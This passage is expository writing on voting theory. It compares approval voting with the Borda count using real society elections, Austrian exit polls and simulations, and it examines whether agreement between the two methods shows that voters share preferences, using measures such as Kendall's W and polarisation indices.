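Regenwetter and Grofman studied ten approval votes in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*. They report that seven fit the size-independent model, and that in all seven the approval winner was also the estimated Borda winner. Regenwetter and colleagues later published the ballot counts and added votes from two more societies that also fit the model. For all nine votes, the estimation formula from the previous section gives the same full order as the approval counts. The table shows seven of them, and the other two are the elections of the Mathematical Association of America and the Institute of Management Sciences worked through earlier.

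| Vote | Ballots naming two candidates | Approvals | Estimated Borda score per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Management Sciences, another election | 418 | c 768, b 713, a 558 | c 1.18, b 1.07, a 0.75 |
| Mathematical Association of America, another election | 280 | b 2,046, c 1,290, a 514 | b 1.37, c 1.21, a 0.42 |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers | 7,491 | a 24,425, b 21,379, c 20,415 | a 1.14, b 0.96, c 0.91 |
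| Professional organisation "A72" | 87 | c 251, a 238, b 176 | c 1.46, a 1.19, b 0.34 |
| Professional organisation "A25" | 5 | b 170, c 146, a 140 | b 1.53, c 0.80, a 0.67 |
| Social Choice and Welfare Society | 4 | a 32, c 30, b 15 | a 1.41, c 0.91, b 0.67 |
| Society for Judgment and Decision Making | 11 | b 32, a 30, c 18 | b 1.07, a 1.04, c 0.89 |

In the three votes that don't fit the model, only five, one and one ballots named two candidates. In one of them, 13 of the 23 one-name ballots were for candidate a, but the only two-name ballot was for b and c, which violates the model. With so few two-name ballots, chance could explain all three failures.

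The two orders agreed in all nine cases, but few of the pairs could have been ordered differently. The orders can differ only because the calculations weight one-name and two-name ballots differently. If x leads or ties y on both kinds of ballot, no choice of weights can put y ahead, and this was the case for 24 of the 27 pairs.

The other three pairs could have reversed. In the second election of the Mathematical Association of America, for example, b led c by 56 percent to 32 percent on the one-name ballots, while c led b by 90 percent to 81 percent on the two-name ballots. Because b's lead was larger than c's, b also came first in the Borda estimate.

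#### Why the estimate favours agreement

The size-independent model assumes that voters' approval lines are independent of their rankings. This excludes one of the main causes of reversals, so a study that relies on the model can miss reversals that happened.

In the earlier example with 100 voters, the park wins the approval vote because half of the library's supporters also approve the park, but the library wins the Borda count by 160 points to 140. An analyst with only the approval ballots would see 30 that approve only the library, 40 that approve only the park and 30 that approve both. The formula would give the park about 157 points and the library 143, so the analyst would wrongly report that the two methods agreed. These ballots also satisfy the model's conditions, so testing the model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

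Because the model assumes that voters' approval cutoffs are independent of their rankings, agreement between the two methods under the model isn't evidence that real voters' cutoffs are independent.

#### Small electorates

Many of these votes, including the Social Choice and Welfare Society's, also had too few voters to establish the order with confidence. Regenwetter and Tsetlin found this by treating the voters as a sample of a larger group. Where they could draw solid conclusions, approval voting tended to agree with Borda, though only under certain statistical assumptions.

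In the Social Choice and Welfare Society's vote, a led c by 2 approvals, and 54 voters approved one of the two but not the other. The standard error of the lead is roughly the square root of 54, or about 7. In the Institute of Management Sciences election discussed earlier, B led C by 130 approvals, with a standard error of about 30. With a few different voters, the society's result could easily have changed, but the institute's probably would not have.

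### Society elections with both kinds of ballot

Comparing the methods directly requires both rankings and approvals. The table covers four votes for which researchers published both Borda and approval results, starting with the two where the winners differed.

| Vote | Options | Winner | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Choice and Welfare Society president, 1999 | 3 | different | at least 1 of 3 |
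| Public Choice Society president, 2006 | 5 | different | 2 of 10 |
| Styrian exit poll, 2015 | 8 | same | 1 of 28 |
| Graz exit poll, 2019 | 6 | same | 4 of 15 |

These votes are too few, and were chosen for too many different reasons, to show how often the two methods disagree in general. The closeness of each contest matters at least as much as the method.

#### The Social Choice and Welfare Society

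In 1999, the Social Choice and Welfare Society, whose members study voting methods, used approval voting for its first contested presidential election. Voters also ranked the candidates. According to *A nail-biting election* (Brams and Fishburn, 2001), the approval winner differed from the candidate who would have won both a Borda count and every head-to-head comparison.

*Going from Theory to Practice* (Brams and Fishburn, 2003) reports that the official winner led by only 2 approvals, but that the runner-up would have won a head-to-head vote by 4 votes and the Borda count by 60 points to 59. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of their votes in head-to-head contests, so the runner-up must have received 3 fewer votes against the third candidate than the official winner did.

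The totals also suggest that fewer people ranked the candidates than cast approval ballots. A complete ranking of three candidates gives out 3 points. If the third candidate got no more than 60 points, the rankings came from at most 59 voters, unless some rankings were incomplete and gave out fewer points. Regenwetter and colleagues list 71 approval ballots. Part of the disagreement between the two methods could therefore come from differences in who filled in each type of ballot.

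Brams and Fishburn call the election essentially a toss-up, in which nobody can say who should have won. Saari (2001), in *Analyzing a nail-biting election*, looks for theoretical reasons for the conflicting outcomes and argues that most positional scoring rules would have elected the Condorcet winner. This is a fair point about the rankings, but it doesn't make the result much more certain, because all those rules use the same small set of ballots. A single voter can erase a one-point Borda lead by swapping two neighbouring candidates.

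The size-independent model does badly when checked against the real rankings from this election. From the approval ballots, it estimates that the official winner, a, leads c by half a Borda point per voter, or about 35 points over 71 voters. In the collected rankings, c leads a by one point.

The estimate fails because only four ballots named two candidates, two for a and b and two for a and c. Candidates a and c each had 26 one-name ballots. Since every two-name ballot included a, the formula places a first or second for every voter. If one of the voters who approved a and b had approved b and c instead, the estimated scores of a and c would be equal. If both had done so, c would lead by half a point. The failure shows the risk of relying on very few two-name ballots, and tells us less about how the model performs in large elections.

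The two methods agreed more closely in the same society's election for its Council. Brams and Fishburn found that approval voting and the Borda count would have elected the same people and ranked the candidates almost identically. Laslier (2003), in *Analysing a preference and approval profile*, used statistical methods that look for structure among candidates and voters, and found essentially the same things from the approval ballots alone as from the rankings. Strategic voting probably doesn't explain the difference between the two races, since Laslier and Rachidi (2017), in *A multi-winner election*, report that earlier studies of the 1999 elections found little reason to worry about it.

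#### The Institute of Management Sciences

In its 1985 experiment, which supplied the earlier comparison of approvals with first choices, the institute also asked members to rank the candidates. Brams and Fishburn use the rankings to work out a head-to-head vote between the two leading candidates, B and C. C leads 901 to 900 before they allocate the 27 supporters of A who expressed no preference between B and C, and the two tie at 914 afterwards. Yet B leads C by 170 in their extrapolated approval count.

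B and C tied head to head, so their Borda order depends only on which did better against A. That was probably B, because C's supporters approved B more often than B's supporters approved C, and so probably also ranked B second more often. The two methods would then agree on the winner, but B's lead would look comfortable in the approval vote even though the contest was close.

The ballots of A's supporters show how this can happen. Of the 166 members who voted for A, 70 ranked B second and 66 ranked C second, but 36 percent approved B and only 23 percent approved C. Those who ranked B second were apparently more willing to approve their second choice than those who ranked C second. The size-independent model rules out this kind of link between rankings and approval lines, yet the approval ballots in this election fit the model.

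#### The Public Choice Society

In 2006 the Public Choice Society, whose members use economics to study political decisions, elected a president from five candidates by approval voting. As an experiment, the ballot also asked voters to rank the candidates. Brams, Hansen and Orrison (2006) analysed the ballots of 37 voters in *Dead Heat*.

| Candidate | Approvals on the analysed ballots | Official approvals | First choices | Borda score |
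|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 19 | 8.53 | 81.5 |
| B | 16 | 17 | 7.20 | 73.5 |
| C | 17 | 18 | 7.53 | 84.5 |
| D | 14 | 15 | 11.20 | 79.5 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 2.53 | 51.0 |

A won the official vote, with one more approval than C. The official totals are higher than the researchers' totals because at least two ballots were lost before the researchers received them. C has the highest Borda score and is also the Condorcet winner, though it beats D by a single vote.

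The methods also put B and D in opposite orders. D was the first choice of almost a third of the voters but came fourth in approvals. Brams and colleagues think that D had a core of strong supporters, while most other voters didn't know D or D's work well and gave D middling to low ranks. This pattern helps D more in the Borda count than in the approval vote.

The Borda scores are less reliable than they look, because only 13 of the 37 voters ranked all five candidates. Ten gave only a first choice, or a tie for first, and 14 ranked only some of the candidates. The researchers filled in these 24 ballots by placing approved candidates above unapproved ones wherever the voter's ranking didn't separate them. They gave any candidates still tied the average of the points for the places they shared.

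This is a reasonable way to use all the information on a ballot, but approvals then helped determine the Borda scores. The comparison is therefore biased towards agreement, though less than it was with the size-independent model. If the 24 voters had completed their own rankings, the two orders might have differed more.

The missing ballots add to the doubt, because one ballot can change the gap between two candidates by up to 4 Borda points, and C led A by only 3. Brams and colleagues themselves describe the differences between the methods as hardly robust.

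### Exit polls in Austria

Larger comparisons come from two regional elections in Styria, Austria. Darmann and Klamler (*Does the rule matter?*, 2023) surveyed 937 people leaving nine polling stations in Graz in 2019. They asked voters to rank six parties and mark the ones they approved of. The questionnaire didn't mention any voting rule, so people had no obvious reason to answer strategically. The figures below are percentages of all first choices, all Borda points and all approvals.

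| Party | First choices | Borda points | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 27.6 | 22.0 | 26.9 |
| People's Party (conservative) | 25.8 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Social Democrats | 16.0 | 18.1 | 14.5 |
| NEOS (liberal) | 8.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Communists | 10.7 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 11.5 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The Greens finish first and the Freedom Party last under both methods. The People's Party and the Social Democrats lead both NEOS and the Communists in the Borda count but trail both in approvals, so the two methods order four of the 15 pairs of parties differently. The correlation between the Borda and approval scores is still 0.86.

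The People's Party and NEOS are a real example of a favourite competing with a compromise. Three times as many voters ranked the People's Party first as ranked NEOS first, and the People's Party has more Borda points. NEOS has more approvals and wins the head-to-head comparison by 51.3 percent to 48.7. P and Q split the three measures the same way in the invented example with ten voters.

All four reversals involve narrow margins. Voters approved 2.12 parties on average, so the Communists' approval lead over the People's Party is about nine voters in a thousand. The widest of the four approval leads, NEOS over the Social Democrats, is about 53 voters in a thousand.

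About 13 percent of respondents gave incompatible ballots. These could account for any of these reversals if they mostly favoured the same parties, but the published results don't show that they did. The researchers also weighted the answers, because Green voters were far more willing to take part than Freedom Party voters. One Freedom Party voter counts about four times as much as one Green voter, so the exact order in the middle of the ranking could depend on relatively few people.

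Exit polls for the 2015 election in the same region produced almost no disagreement. *An Analysis of the Styrian Parliamentary Elections in 2015 and 2019* (Klamler, 2024) found that both methods put eight parties in the same order, except for the Greens, who came third in the Borda count, and the Freedom Party, which came third in approvals. Unlike in the contest between NEOS and the People's Party, the approval vote favoured the more polarising party, the Freedom Party.

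A third of the 2015 rankings were incomplete, compared with 7 percent in 2019, and Klamler completed them using a statistical model that allows ties. As with the Public Choice Society, some of the agreement might come from how the gaps were filled.

Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, analysed a separate online survey about the 2015 election. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the answers to see how much a result depends on who responded, and found a rather high consensus among the voting rules they compared. The 2019 results are a reason not to assume that this consensus holds generally, even in one region.

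### Laboratory elections

In a laboratory, researchers can assign voters' preferences by setting how much each outcome pays them. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016), groups of seven people voted on the same four options in a series of eight elections.

| Voters | Option A pays | Option B pays | Option C pays | Option D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
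| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |

D is everyone's second choice, the Condorcet winner and the option with the highest total payoff. If voters rank the options honestly, D wins the Borda count with 14 points, ahead of C with 11, B with 9 and A with 8. The result of an approval vote depends on how many options each voter approves. If everyone approves only their favourite, B wins with three approvals, although the other four voters like it least. If everyone approves two options, D wins with approvals from all seven voters.

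In the experiment, both methods elected D at high rates, even when voters didn't know each other's preferences and could learn only from past results. Under plurality, voters without that information almost never elected D. Many participants must therefore have approved a second choice in the approval elections.

The experiment compares elections held under each method, not two counts of the same voters' sincere ballots. Its payoffs also include a single obvious compromise. In the payoff experiments described earlier, where voters chose between an equal split and a more efficient option, the Borda count and approval voting often produced different compromises, so agreement in the laboratory depends heavily on the preferences the researcher assigns.

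### What happens to the options that voters don't rank?

Ranking a long list is tedious, and many voters stop early. Even among specialists, only about a third of the Public Choice Society's voters ranked all five candidates. Two-thirds of the Styrian respondents ranked all eight parties in 2015. A vote on ten or more proposals will probably produce many incomplete rankings, and someone has to decide how many Borda points the unranked proposals get.

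In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) apply three ways of scoring ballots that rank only some of the options to 421 American ranked-ballot elections held between 2004 and 2023. With m options, they give a first choice m points instead of m − 1, which doesn't change the order when all rankings are complete.

- The untreated count gives the ranked options m, m − 1 and so on, and the unranked ones nothing.
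- The modified count gives the ranked options k, k − 1 and so on down to 1, and the unranked ones nothing.
- The averaged count gives the ranked options m, m − 1 and so on, and divides the remaining points equally among the unranked ones, so each gets (m − k + 1)/2.

Fox and Bruyns prefer the averaged count because every voter then gives out the same number of points. Under the modified count, a voter who ranks three of five candidates gives out 6 points, while one who ranks all five gives out 15.

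How a Borda count scores incomplete rankings can decide whether it agrees with an approval vote. Suppose nine voters consider three proposals. Four rank and approve only x. The other five rank y first, x second and z third, and approve y and x. Proposal x wins the approval vote by 9 to 5. If first, second and third places always earn 3, 2 and 1 points, x also wins the Borda count, by 22 to 15. If a voter who ranks only one proposal gives it 1 point instead of 3, y wins by 15 to 14.

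| Treatment | Points from a voter who ranks only x | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3 for x | 22 | 15 | 5 |
| Modified | 1 for x | 14 | 15 | 5 |
| Averaged | 3 for x, 1.5 each for y and z | 22 | 21 | 11 |

The Borda winner is x under the untreated and averaged counts and y under the modified count. None of the three counts can recover the rankings that the four voters left out. If all four would have ranked y second, y would have won a complete Borda count by 23 points to 22, and the agreement that the averaged count shows would be false.

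Another shortcut is to treat every option a voter ranks as approved. A University of Rochester page does this for a small vote on 12 proposals, in which voters ranked up to four. Its Borda-like score gives 3, 2, 1 and 1 points for first to fourth place. Proposal 8 comes first on both measures, and only three of the 66 pairs of proposals change order. Two of those pairs involve proposal 6, which is second by number of mentions but fourth by points, with proposals 12 and 9 moving ahead of it. Eight voters ranked proposal 6, but six of them put it third. Proposal 12 has only six mentions, but four are first places.

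Both results come from a single ballot, so the approvals are automatically compatible with the rankings. Voters may also stop ranking before they run out of acceptable proposals, or go on to rank unacceptable ones. The Rochester figures therefore show how giving points for each place changes the order of the proposals, but they don't test how voters would fill in a real approval ballot.

In large elections, the treatment of incomplete rankings can change the margin considerably even if it doesn't change the order. Fox and Bruyns tabulate the ballots from Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, in which about 56,000 of 188,600 voters named only one of the three main candidates. On ballots that named two, they put the remaining candidate third. The three treatments give these totals.

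| Treatment | Begich | Peltola | Palin | Begich's lead over Peltola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 333,003 | 326,920 | 303,653 | 6,083 |
| Modified | 310,641 | 279,620 | 261,299 | 31,021 |
| Averaged | 400,243.5 | 375,457 | 355,899.5 | 24,786.5 |

Begich's lead is five times as large under the modified count as under the untreated one. Peltola had more than twice as many one-name ballots as Begich, and each of hers gave her 3 points in the untreated count but only 1 in the modified count.

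## Does agreement show that voters want the same things?

In 2019, the computer science department at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf let its students decide how to spend €20,000 on improving their course. The Borda scores and the approval counts put all eight proposals in the same order. Ebbinghaus (2019) concludes from this in *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* that the 142 voters were "mostly aligned in their desires".

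Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If voters have similar preferences, their Borda and approval rankings agree.
2. These voters' Borda and approval rankings agree.
3. So these voters have similar preferences.

Agreement between the Borda and approval rankings doesn't show that voters want similar things, because voters with dissimilar preferences can also produce rankings that agree. If all voters rank the proposals identically, approval counts can't reverse the Borda order, but agreement doesn't imply that their rankings are identical or even similar.

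Ebbinghaus supports the inference by describing two ways the orders could have differed. A small group could have pushed up a proposal that the majority didn't approve, or a majority with varied top choices could have approved the same proposal as a lower choice. These are the favourite and the compromise from the ten-voter example. Agreement is some evidence that neither had much effect in Düsseldorf. But voters can disagree in other ways, such as by splitting into two large camps with opposite rankings.

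### Kendall's W

To test the argument we need a measure of homogeneity, the degree to which voters rank the proposals alike. A common one is Kendall's W. With n voters and m proposals,

W = 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

A proposal's rank sum is the total of the places voters give it, so a proposal that all n voters rank first has a rank sum of n. S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their mean. With m proposals, the largest possible value of S is n²(m³ − m)/12, which occurs when all the rankings are identical. W is S divided by this maximum, so it is 1 if everyone has the same ranking and 0 if all the rank sums are equal.

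A proposal gets m − r Borda points from each voter who ranks it in place r, so its rank sum is nm minus its Borda score. W therefore depends only on how spread out the Borda scores are, and moving every voter's approval line would not change it.

In a large electorate, W is also almost equal to the average rank correlation between voters. Spearman's coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and its average over all pairs of n voters is (nW − 1)/(n − 1). In the 2019 Graz exit poll, the parties' shares of the Borda points give a W of about 0.16, so two voters picked at random had, on average, only slightly similar rankings. Borda and approval voting still agreed on the winner and on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs of parties.

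With 937 respondents, a W of 0.16 is far too high to be due to chance. But a significance test for W only checks whether voters rank the options completely at random, and a large electorate can produce a significant result even when its members disagree about most things.

### Opposed voters whose rankings agree

Suppose 52 voters rank three proposals a, b, c and 48 rank them c, b, a. In each group, half the voters approve one proposal and half approve two.

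| Voters | Ranking | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | a, b, c | a |
| 26 | a, b, c | a and b |
| 24 | c, b, a | c |
| 24 | c, b, a | c and b |

| Proposal | Rank sum | Borda score | Approval count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 196 | 104 | 52 |
| b | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| c | 204 | 96 | 48 |

Each Borda score is exactly twice the approval count, so the two methods rank the proposals in the same order and their scores have a correlation of 1. But S is only 16 + 0 + 16 = 32, so W is 0.0016. Every voter in the larger camp disagrees with every voter in the smaller one about the order of every pair of proposals.

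The agreement comes from four voters. A voter who ranks a, b, c and approves only a cancels out one who ranks c, b, a and approves c and b, because together they give every proposal two Borda points and one approval. Likewise, a voter who ranks a, b, c and approves a and b cancels out one who ranks c, b, a and approves only c. Removing 48 such pairs leaves four voters, who all rank a, b, c. Two of them approve only a, and two approve a and b.

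We can do the same to any electorate by adding a voter with any ranking and another with the opposite ranking who approves exactly the proposals that the first one doesn't. The gaps between the Borda scores and between the approval counts stay the same. S doesn't change, but n grows by two, so W falls. Repeating this brings W as close to 0 as we like. So a much larger and deeply divided electorate can produce any agreement between the Borda and approval rankings that a group of like-minded voters can.

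### Similar voters whose rankings disagree

Now suppose 100 voters agree about six proposals in every respect except the order of the top two.

| Voters | Ranking | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | x, y, c, d, e, f | x and y |
| 49 | y, x, c, d, e, f | y |

All 100 voters rank the same four proposals third to sixth, in the same order. Of these voters, 51 rank proposal x first and y second, and 49 rank y first and x second. The rank sums are 149, 151, 300, 400, 500 and 600, so Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.97. Proposal x wins the Borda count by 451 points to 449, but y wins the approval vote by 100 to 51.

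W can be even higher. With three proposals, suppose 999 voters rank x, y, z and approve the first two, while one voter ranks y, x, z and approves only y. W is then 0.999, but x wins the Borda count and y wins the approval vote. Only a W of exactly 1 rules out a reversal, so the first premise is false for voters whose rankings are very similar but not identical.

### How much evidence is agreement?

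Agreement between the two rankings could still be evidence that voters want similar things. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the rankings agree when voters want similar things, compared with when voters are divided.

Suppose, for illustration, that the methods agree in 95 percent of homogeneous electorates and 85 percent of divided ones. Someone who thought the two kinds of electorate were equally likely should, after seeing the methods agree, raise the probability of a homogeneous one from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent. Disagreement would be more informative, lowering the probability from 50 percent to 25 percent, because it occurs in 5 percent of homogeneous electorates and 15 percent of divided ones.

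Published results for three proposals and a very large electorate allow a rough check. W is close to 0 under impartial culture, where rankings are random. It averages about 0.14 under Wilson and Pritchard's assumption that every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, because some rankings then tend to be more popular than others. The first row of the table follows from the correlation of 0.87 that Gehrlein's formula gives for three proposals.

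| Assumption | Same winner, everyone approves one | Same winner, everyone approves two | Same full order, either line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 76% | 76% | 59% |
| Every division equally likely | 82% | 69% | 56% |

If every voter approves one proposal, the Borda count and the approval vote pick the same winner slightly more often in the more homogeneous electorates, so seeing them agree raises a 50 percent prior that the electorate is one of these to 52 percent. If every voter approves two, agreement is less common in the more homogeneous electorates, so it is slight evidence against homogeneity. When a large bloc of voters shares a ranking and approves its top two proposals, it gives both the same number of approvals, and the other voters decide which of the two gets more.

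The effect can be larger when voters approve different numbers of proposals. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko (2006), in *Exploratory Analysis of Similarities Between Common Social Choice Rules*, simulated elections with 85 voters and five proposals. In one set of 10,000 elections, every ranking was random. In another, many voters copied earlier voters' rankings, and the second voter had a 50% chance of copying the first. In both sets, each voter approved a random number of proposals from one to four. Borda and this form of approval voting were close together in the paper's tree diagram once there was enough copying.

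The paper also reports how often each method chose the Condorcet winner when there was one, which limits how often the two methods could have agreed. For instance, if Borda chooses the Condorcet winner in 85 percent of those elections and approval does in 52 percent, they must choose different winners in at least 33 percent of them.

| Elections with a Condorcet winner | Random rankings | Copied rankings |
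|---|---|---|
| Borda chooses the Condorcet winner | 85% | 87% |
| Approval chooses the Condorcet winner | 52% | 86% |
| The two choose the same winner | 37% to 67% | 73% to 98% |

Agreement was therefore more common with copying, and seeing it should raise a 50 percent prior probability of copying to somewhere between 52 and 73 percent. This is the most favourable evidence for inferring from agreement that voters want the same things, but it concerns only one kind of similarity. Copying produces large blocs of voters with the same ranking, and two of those blocs can be completely opposed. The simulation compares blocs with random scatter, whereas someone who says that voters want the same things usually also means that there are no opposed camps.

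Hashemi and Endriss (2014), in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, generated a million random electorates, each with 50 voters ranking five alternatives. Borda and plurality chose the same winner less often when the voters' rankings were further apart on average. Plurality was the only form of approval voting they tested. Similar preferences therefore tend to go with agreement between the two methods, at least in simulations where other things stay equal.

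*Consensus in organizations* (Popov, Popova and Regenwetter, 2014) compared seven voting methods on 12 presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with five candidates and roughly 13,000 to 20,000 voters. The methods agreed remarkably well, especially on the best and worst candidates. They included Borda, plurality and antiplurality, but not approval voting itself. With five candidates, antiplurality is equivalent to an approval vote in which every voter approves their top four.

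*A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data* (Diaconis, 1989) develops a way to break rankings down into separate patterns and applies it to an election in which 5,738 people ranked five candidates. An American Mathematical Society essay sums up the finding as "psychologists just don't get along". This election may not be one of the 12 that Popov and colleagues studied, so the two results don't prove that the voting methods agreed in it. Still, they make it hard to assume that voters agree whenever the methods do.

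A better explanation for much of the agreement is that the contests weren't close. If one proposal is well ahead of another on most measures, moderate differences in voters' cutoffs for approval won't reverse their order. Voters with similar preferences usually produce wide margins, but so does a divided electorate in which one camp is much larger, or one that agrees only on a single popular proposal.

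### What agreement does support

When Borda and approval voting agree, the result doesn't depend on which one the organisers chose. A committee divided over which method to use can therefore announce the winner without settling that disagreement.

Agreement between the Borda and approval rankings is weaker evidence that voters want the same things when the two methods have little chance to disagree. In Düsseldorf they had less chance than usual, because both tallies came from the same list. Ebbinghaus and Mauve (2020), in *decide*, explain that students first selected the proposals they supported and then ranked them. A first place earned 8 points, a second place 7, and so on, while an unlisted proposal earned nothing. A proposal's Borda score is therefore its approval count multiplied by the average points it got from the students who listed it.

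| Proposal number | First choices | Approvals | Average points per approval | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 790 | 40 | 105 | 7.0 | 730 |
| 821 | 17 | 74 | 6.4 | 475 |
| 823 | 25 | 69 | 6.5 | 449 |
| 774 | 14 | 61 | 6.0 | 368 |
| 746 | 12 | 55 | 6.0 | 331 |
| 748 | 25 | 47 | 6.8 | 321 |
| 755 | 5 | 39 | 5.4 | 210 |
| 851 | 4 | 35 | 5.3 | 187 |

Most students listed three proposals or fewer, so nearly every listing was worth at least 5 points. The average points per listing range only from 5.3 to 7.0 across proposals, while the most popular proposal has three times as many approvals as the least popular. The number of approvals therefore largely determines the Borda order.

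Treating unlisted proposals differently might have reversed the order of proposals 748 and 746. Under the averaged count described earlier, an unlisted proposal would get about 3.1 points on average. Proposal 748 is missing from 95 lists and 746 from 87. If those lists are of similar lengths, 748 would gain about 25 points on 746, more than enough to close the current 10-point gap. But the lists may well differ in length, since 748 had twice as many first choices and some of its supporters may have listed nothing else, so the order could also have stayed the same.

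Other voting methods can give different results even when these two agree. If only first choices are counted, proposal 821 drops from second place to fourth. Ebbinghaus notes that if students could have approved only their top two, proposal 851 would have won funding instead of 755. Proposal 851 leads 755 by 11 to 8 on that count, and the budget could fund only one of them.

Organisers can test how secure a result is by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the ballots and checking whether the methods still agree. Popov and colleagues did this with their elections and found that the methods agreed even in relatively small samples. The test shows whether the agreement depends on a handful of voters, as it does in the example with 52 and 48.

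### Measuring similarity directly

Anyone who has the individual rankings can measure how similar they are without comparing two voting methods. Kendall's W is a natural first step, but it has a serious weakness. It is 0 both for a polarised electorate, where two equal camps have opposite rankings, and for a scattered one, where every possible ranking is equally common.

The average correlation between voters has the same weakness, since it is nearly the same number. A simple chart of the individual correlations would distinguish an electorate split into two opposed camps from one with evenly spread rankings. In a large electorate with two equal and opposed camps, half the pairs of voters have a correlation of 1 and half have −1. If all six rankings of three proposals are equally common, a sixth of the pairs have a correlation of 1, a sixth have −1, a third have 0.5 and a third have −0.5.

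Another approach is to look for clusters of voters with similar rankings. Laslier used related statistical methods to analyze the Social Choice and Welfare Society's Council election, and he also demonstrated them on an invented example with a known structure.

Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, use clusters to build separate measures of polarisation and diversity. They define the distance between two rankings as the number of pairs of proposals that the rankings order differently. They then find the single ranking with the smallest total distance to all the voters' rankings, and call that total κ₁. For κ₂, they choose the two rankings that give the smallest total when each voter's distance is measured to the nearer one. κₖ is the same total with k rankings, measuring each voter's distance to the nearest.

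With 52 voters who rank a, b, c and 48 who rank c, b, a, the best single ranking is a, b, c. Each of the 48 is three pairs away from it, so κ₁ is 144. Two rankings represent everyone perfectly, so κ₂ is 0. A large drop from κ₁ to κ₂ is a sign of two camps, and the polarisation index is based on it:

polarisation = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (n × m(m − 1)/2)

In a diverse electorate, the distances stay high even with several representative rankings. The diversity index adds them up, giving less weight to the later ones:

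diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + …) / (n × m(m − 1)/2)

The third index, agreement, is older. It averages, over all pairs of proposals, the absolute difference between the share of voters who prefer one proposal and the share who prefer the other. The table gives the results for several electorates. The first three have three proposals and many voters.

| Electorate | W | Agreement | Diversity | Polarisation |
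|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same ranking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal camps with opposite rankings | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All six rankings equally common | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| The camps of 52 and 48 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| The 51 and 49 who differ on one pair | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Matching Borda and approval rankings don't show that voters want the same things. The two rankings match perfectly in the example with camps of 52 and 48 voters, even though that electorate is almost as polarised as it can be. In the example with camps of 51 and 49, the voters score close to perfect agreement, but the rankings differ.

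With three proposals, the scattered electorate still scores 0.56 on polarisation, because if you pick any two opposite rankings, every other ranking is close to one of them. The index works better for longer lists. Faliszewski and colleagues report a polarisation of 0.23 for eight proposals and 0.13 for 20 when every ranking is equally common. The diversity index is harder to compare between elections, since its value for a fully scattered electorate grows with the number of proposals.

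Finding the best representative rankings is also hard. Even for a single representative, no known method solves every large case quickly. One shortcut is to consider only rankings that voters submitted, which at most doubles the total distance. With five proposals there are only 120 rankings, so a computer can easily check them all when looking for one or two representatives.

Hashemi and Endriss treated a low agreement score as a sign of diversity, while others read it as polarisation. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that the score measures only disagreement, and the second and third rows of the table support this view.

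#### Using approvals as well

Rankings alone don't show whether voters want the same things. The three travellers in the first section ranked the cities the same way, so W is 1, but one would have accepted three cities, another two and the third only one.

A combined measure can take this into account by averaging, for each pair of voters, the share of pairs of proposals they order differently and the share of proposals that only one of them approves. The result is 0 for voters who agree completely. It averages 0.22 for the travellers, all of it from the approvals. It averages 0.06 for the 51 and 49 and 0.50 for the camps of 52 and 48. The equal weighting is a choice, and someone who cares mainly about what voters will accept could give the approvals more weight. Like W, this average doesn't distinguish opposed camps from random scatter.

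Patterns in approval ballots can reveal camps of voters even without rankings. In the example with 52 and 48 voters, many people approve b along with a or c, but nobody approves both a and c. In *Expressive Ballots for Voting Systems and Political Analysis*, Delemazure (2025) develops methods that use such patterns to place candidates on a line from left to right, assuming that candidates with the same supporters probably have similar platforms. The thesis also uses rankings to find the pairs of candidates that divide voters most.

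Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, adapt the three kinds of index to approval ballots. One of their agreement indices uses a central ballot containing every proposal that at least half the voters approve. It counts the proposals on which each voter's ballot differs from the central ballot, divides the total by the number of approvals or disapprovals, whichever is smaller, and subtracts the result from 1. Voters with identical ballots score 1. Two equal parties that approve opposite halves of the list score 0, so here too a low score doesn't distinguish polarisation from scatter. To measure polarisation, the 2026 paper splits the voters into two clusters and compares agreement within the clusters with agreement overall.

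The published totals are enough to calculate the agreement index for Düsseldorf. Only proposals 790 and 821 had the approval of at least half the students, so the central ballot contains only those two. The students' ballots differ from it in 411 places in total and contain 485 approvals, which gives an index of 1 − 411/485, or 0.15. Without proposal 790, the index would be 0.02.

The index may understate how much the students agreed, because they were asked to choose the proposals that were important to them and could leave one out without opposing it. But their first choices were scattered too. Two students picked at random had a 17 percent chance of sharing a first choice, compared with 12.5 percent if everyone had chosen at random. Three-quarters of the students supported proposal 790, for more programming language courses, but no other proposal had the support of much more than half.
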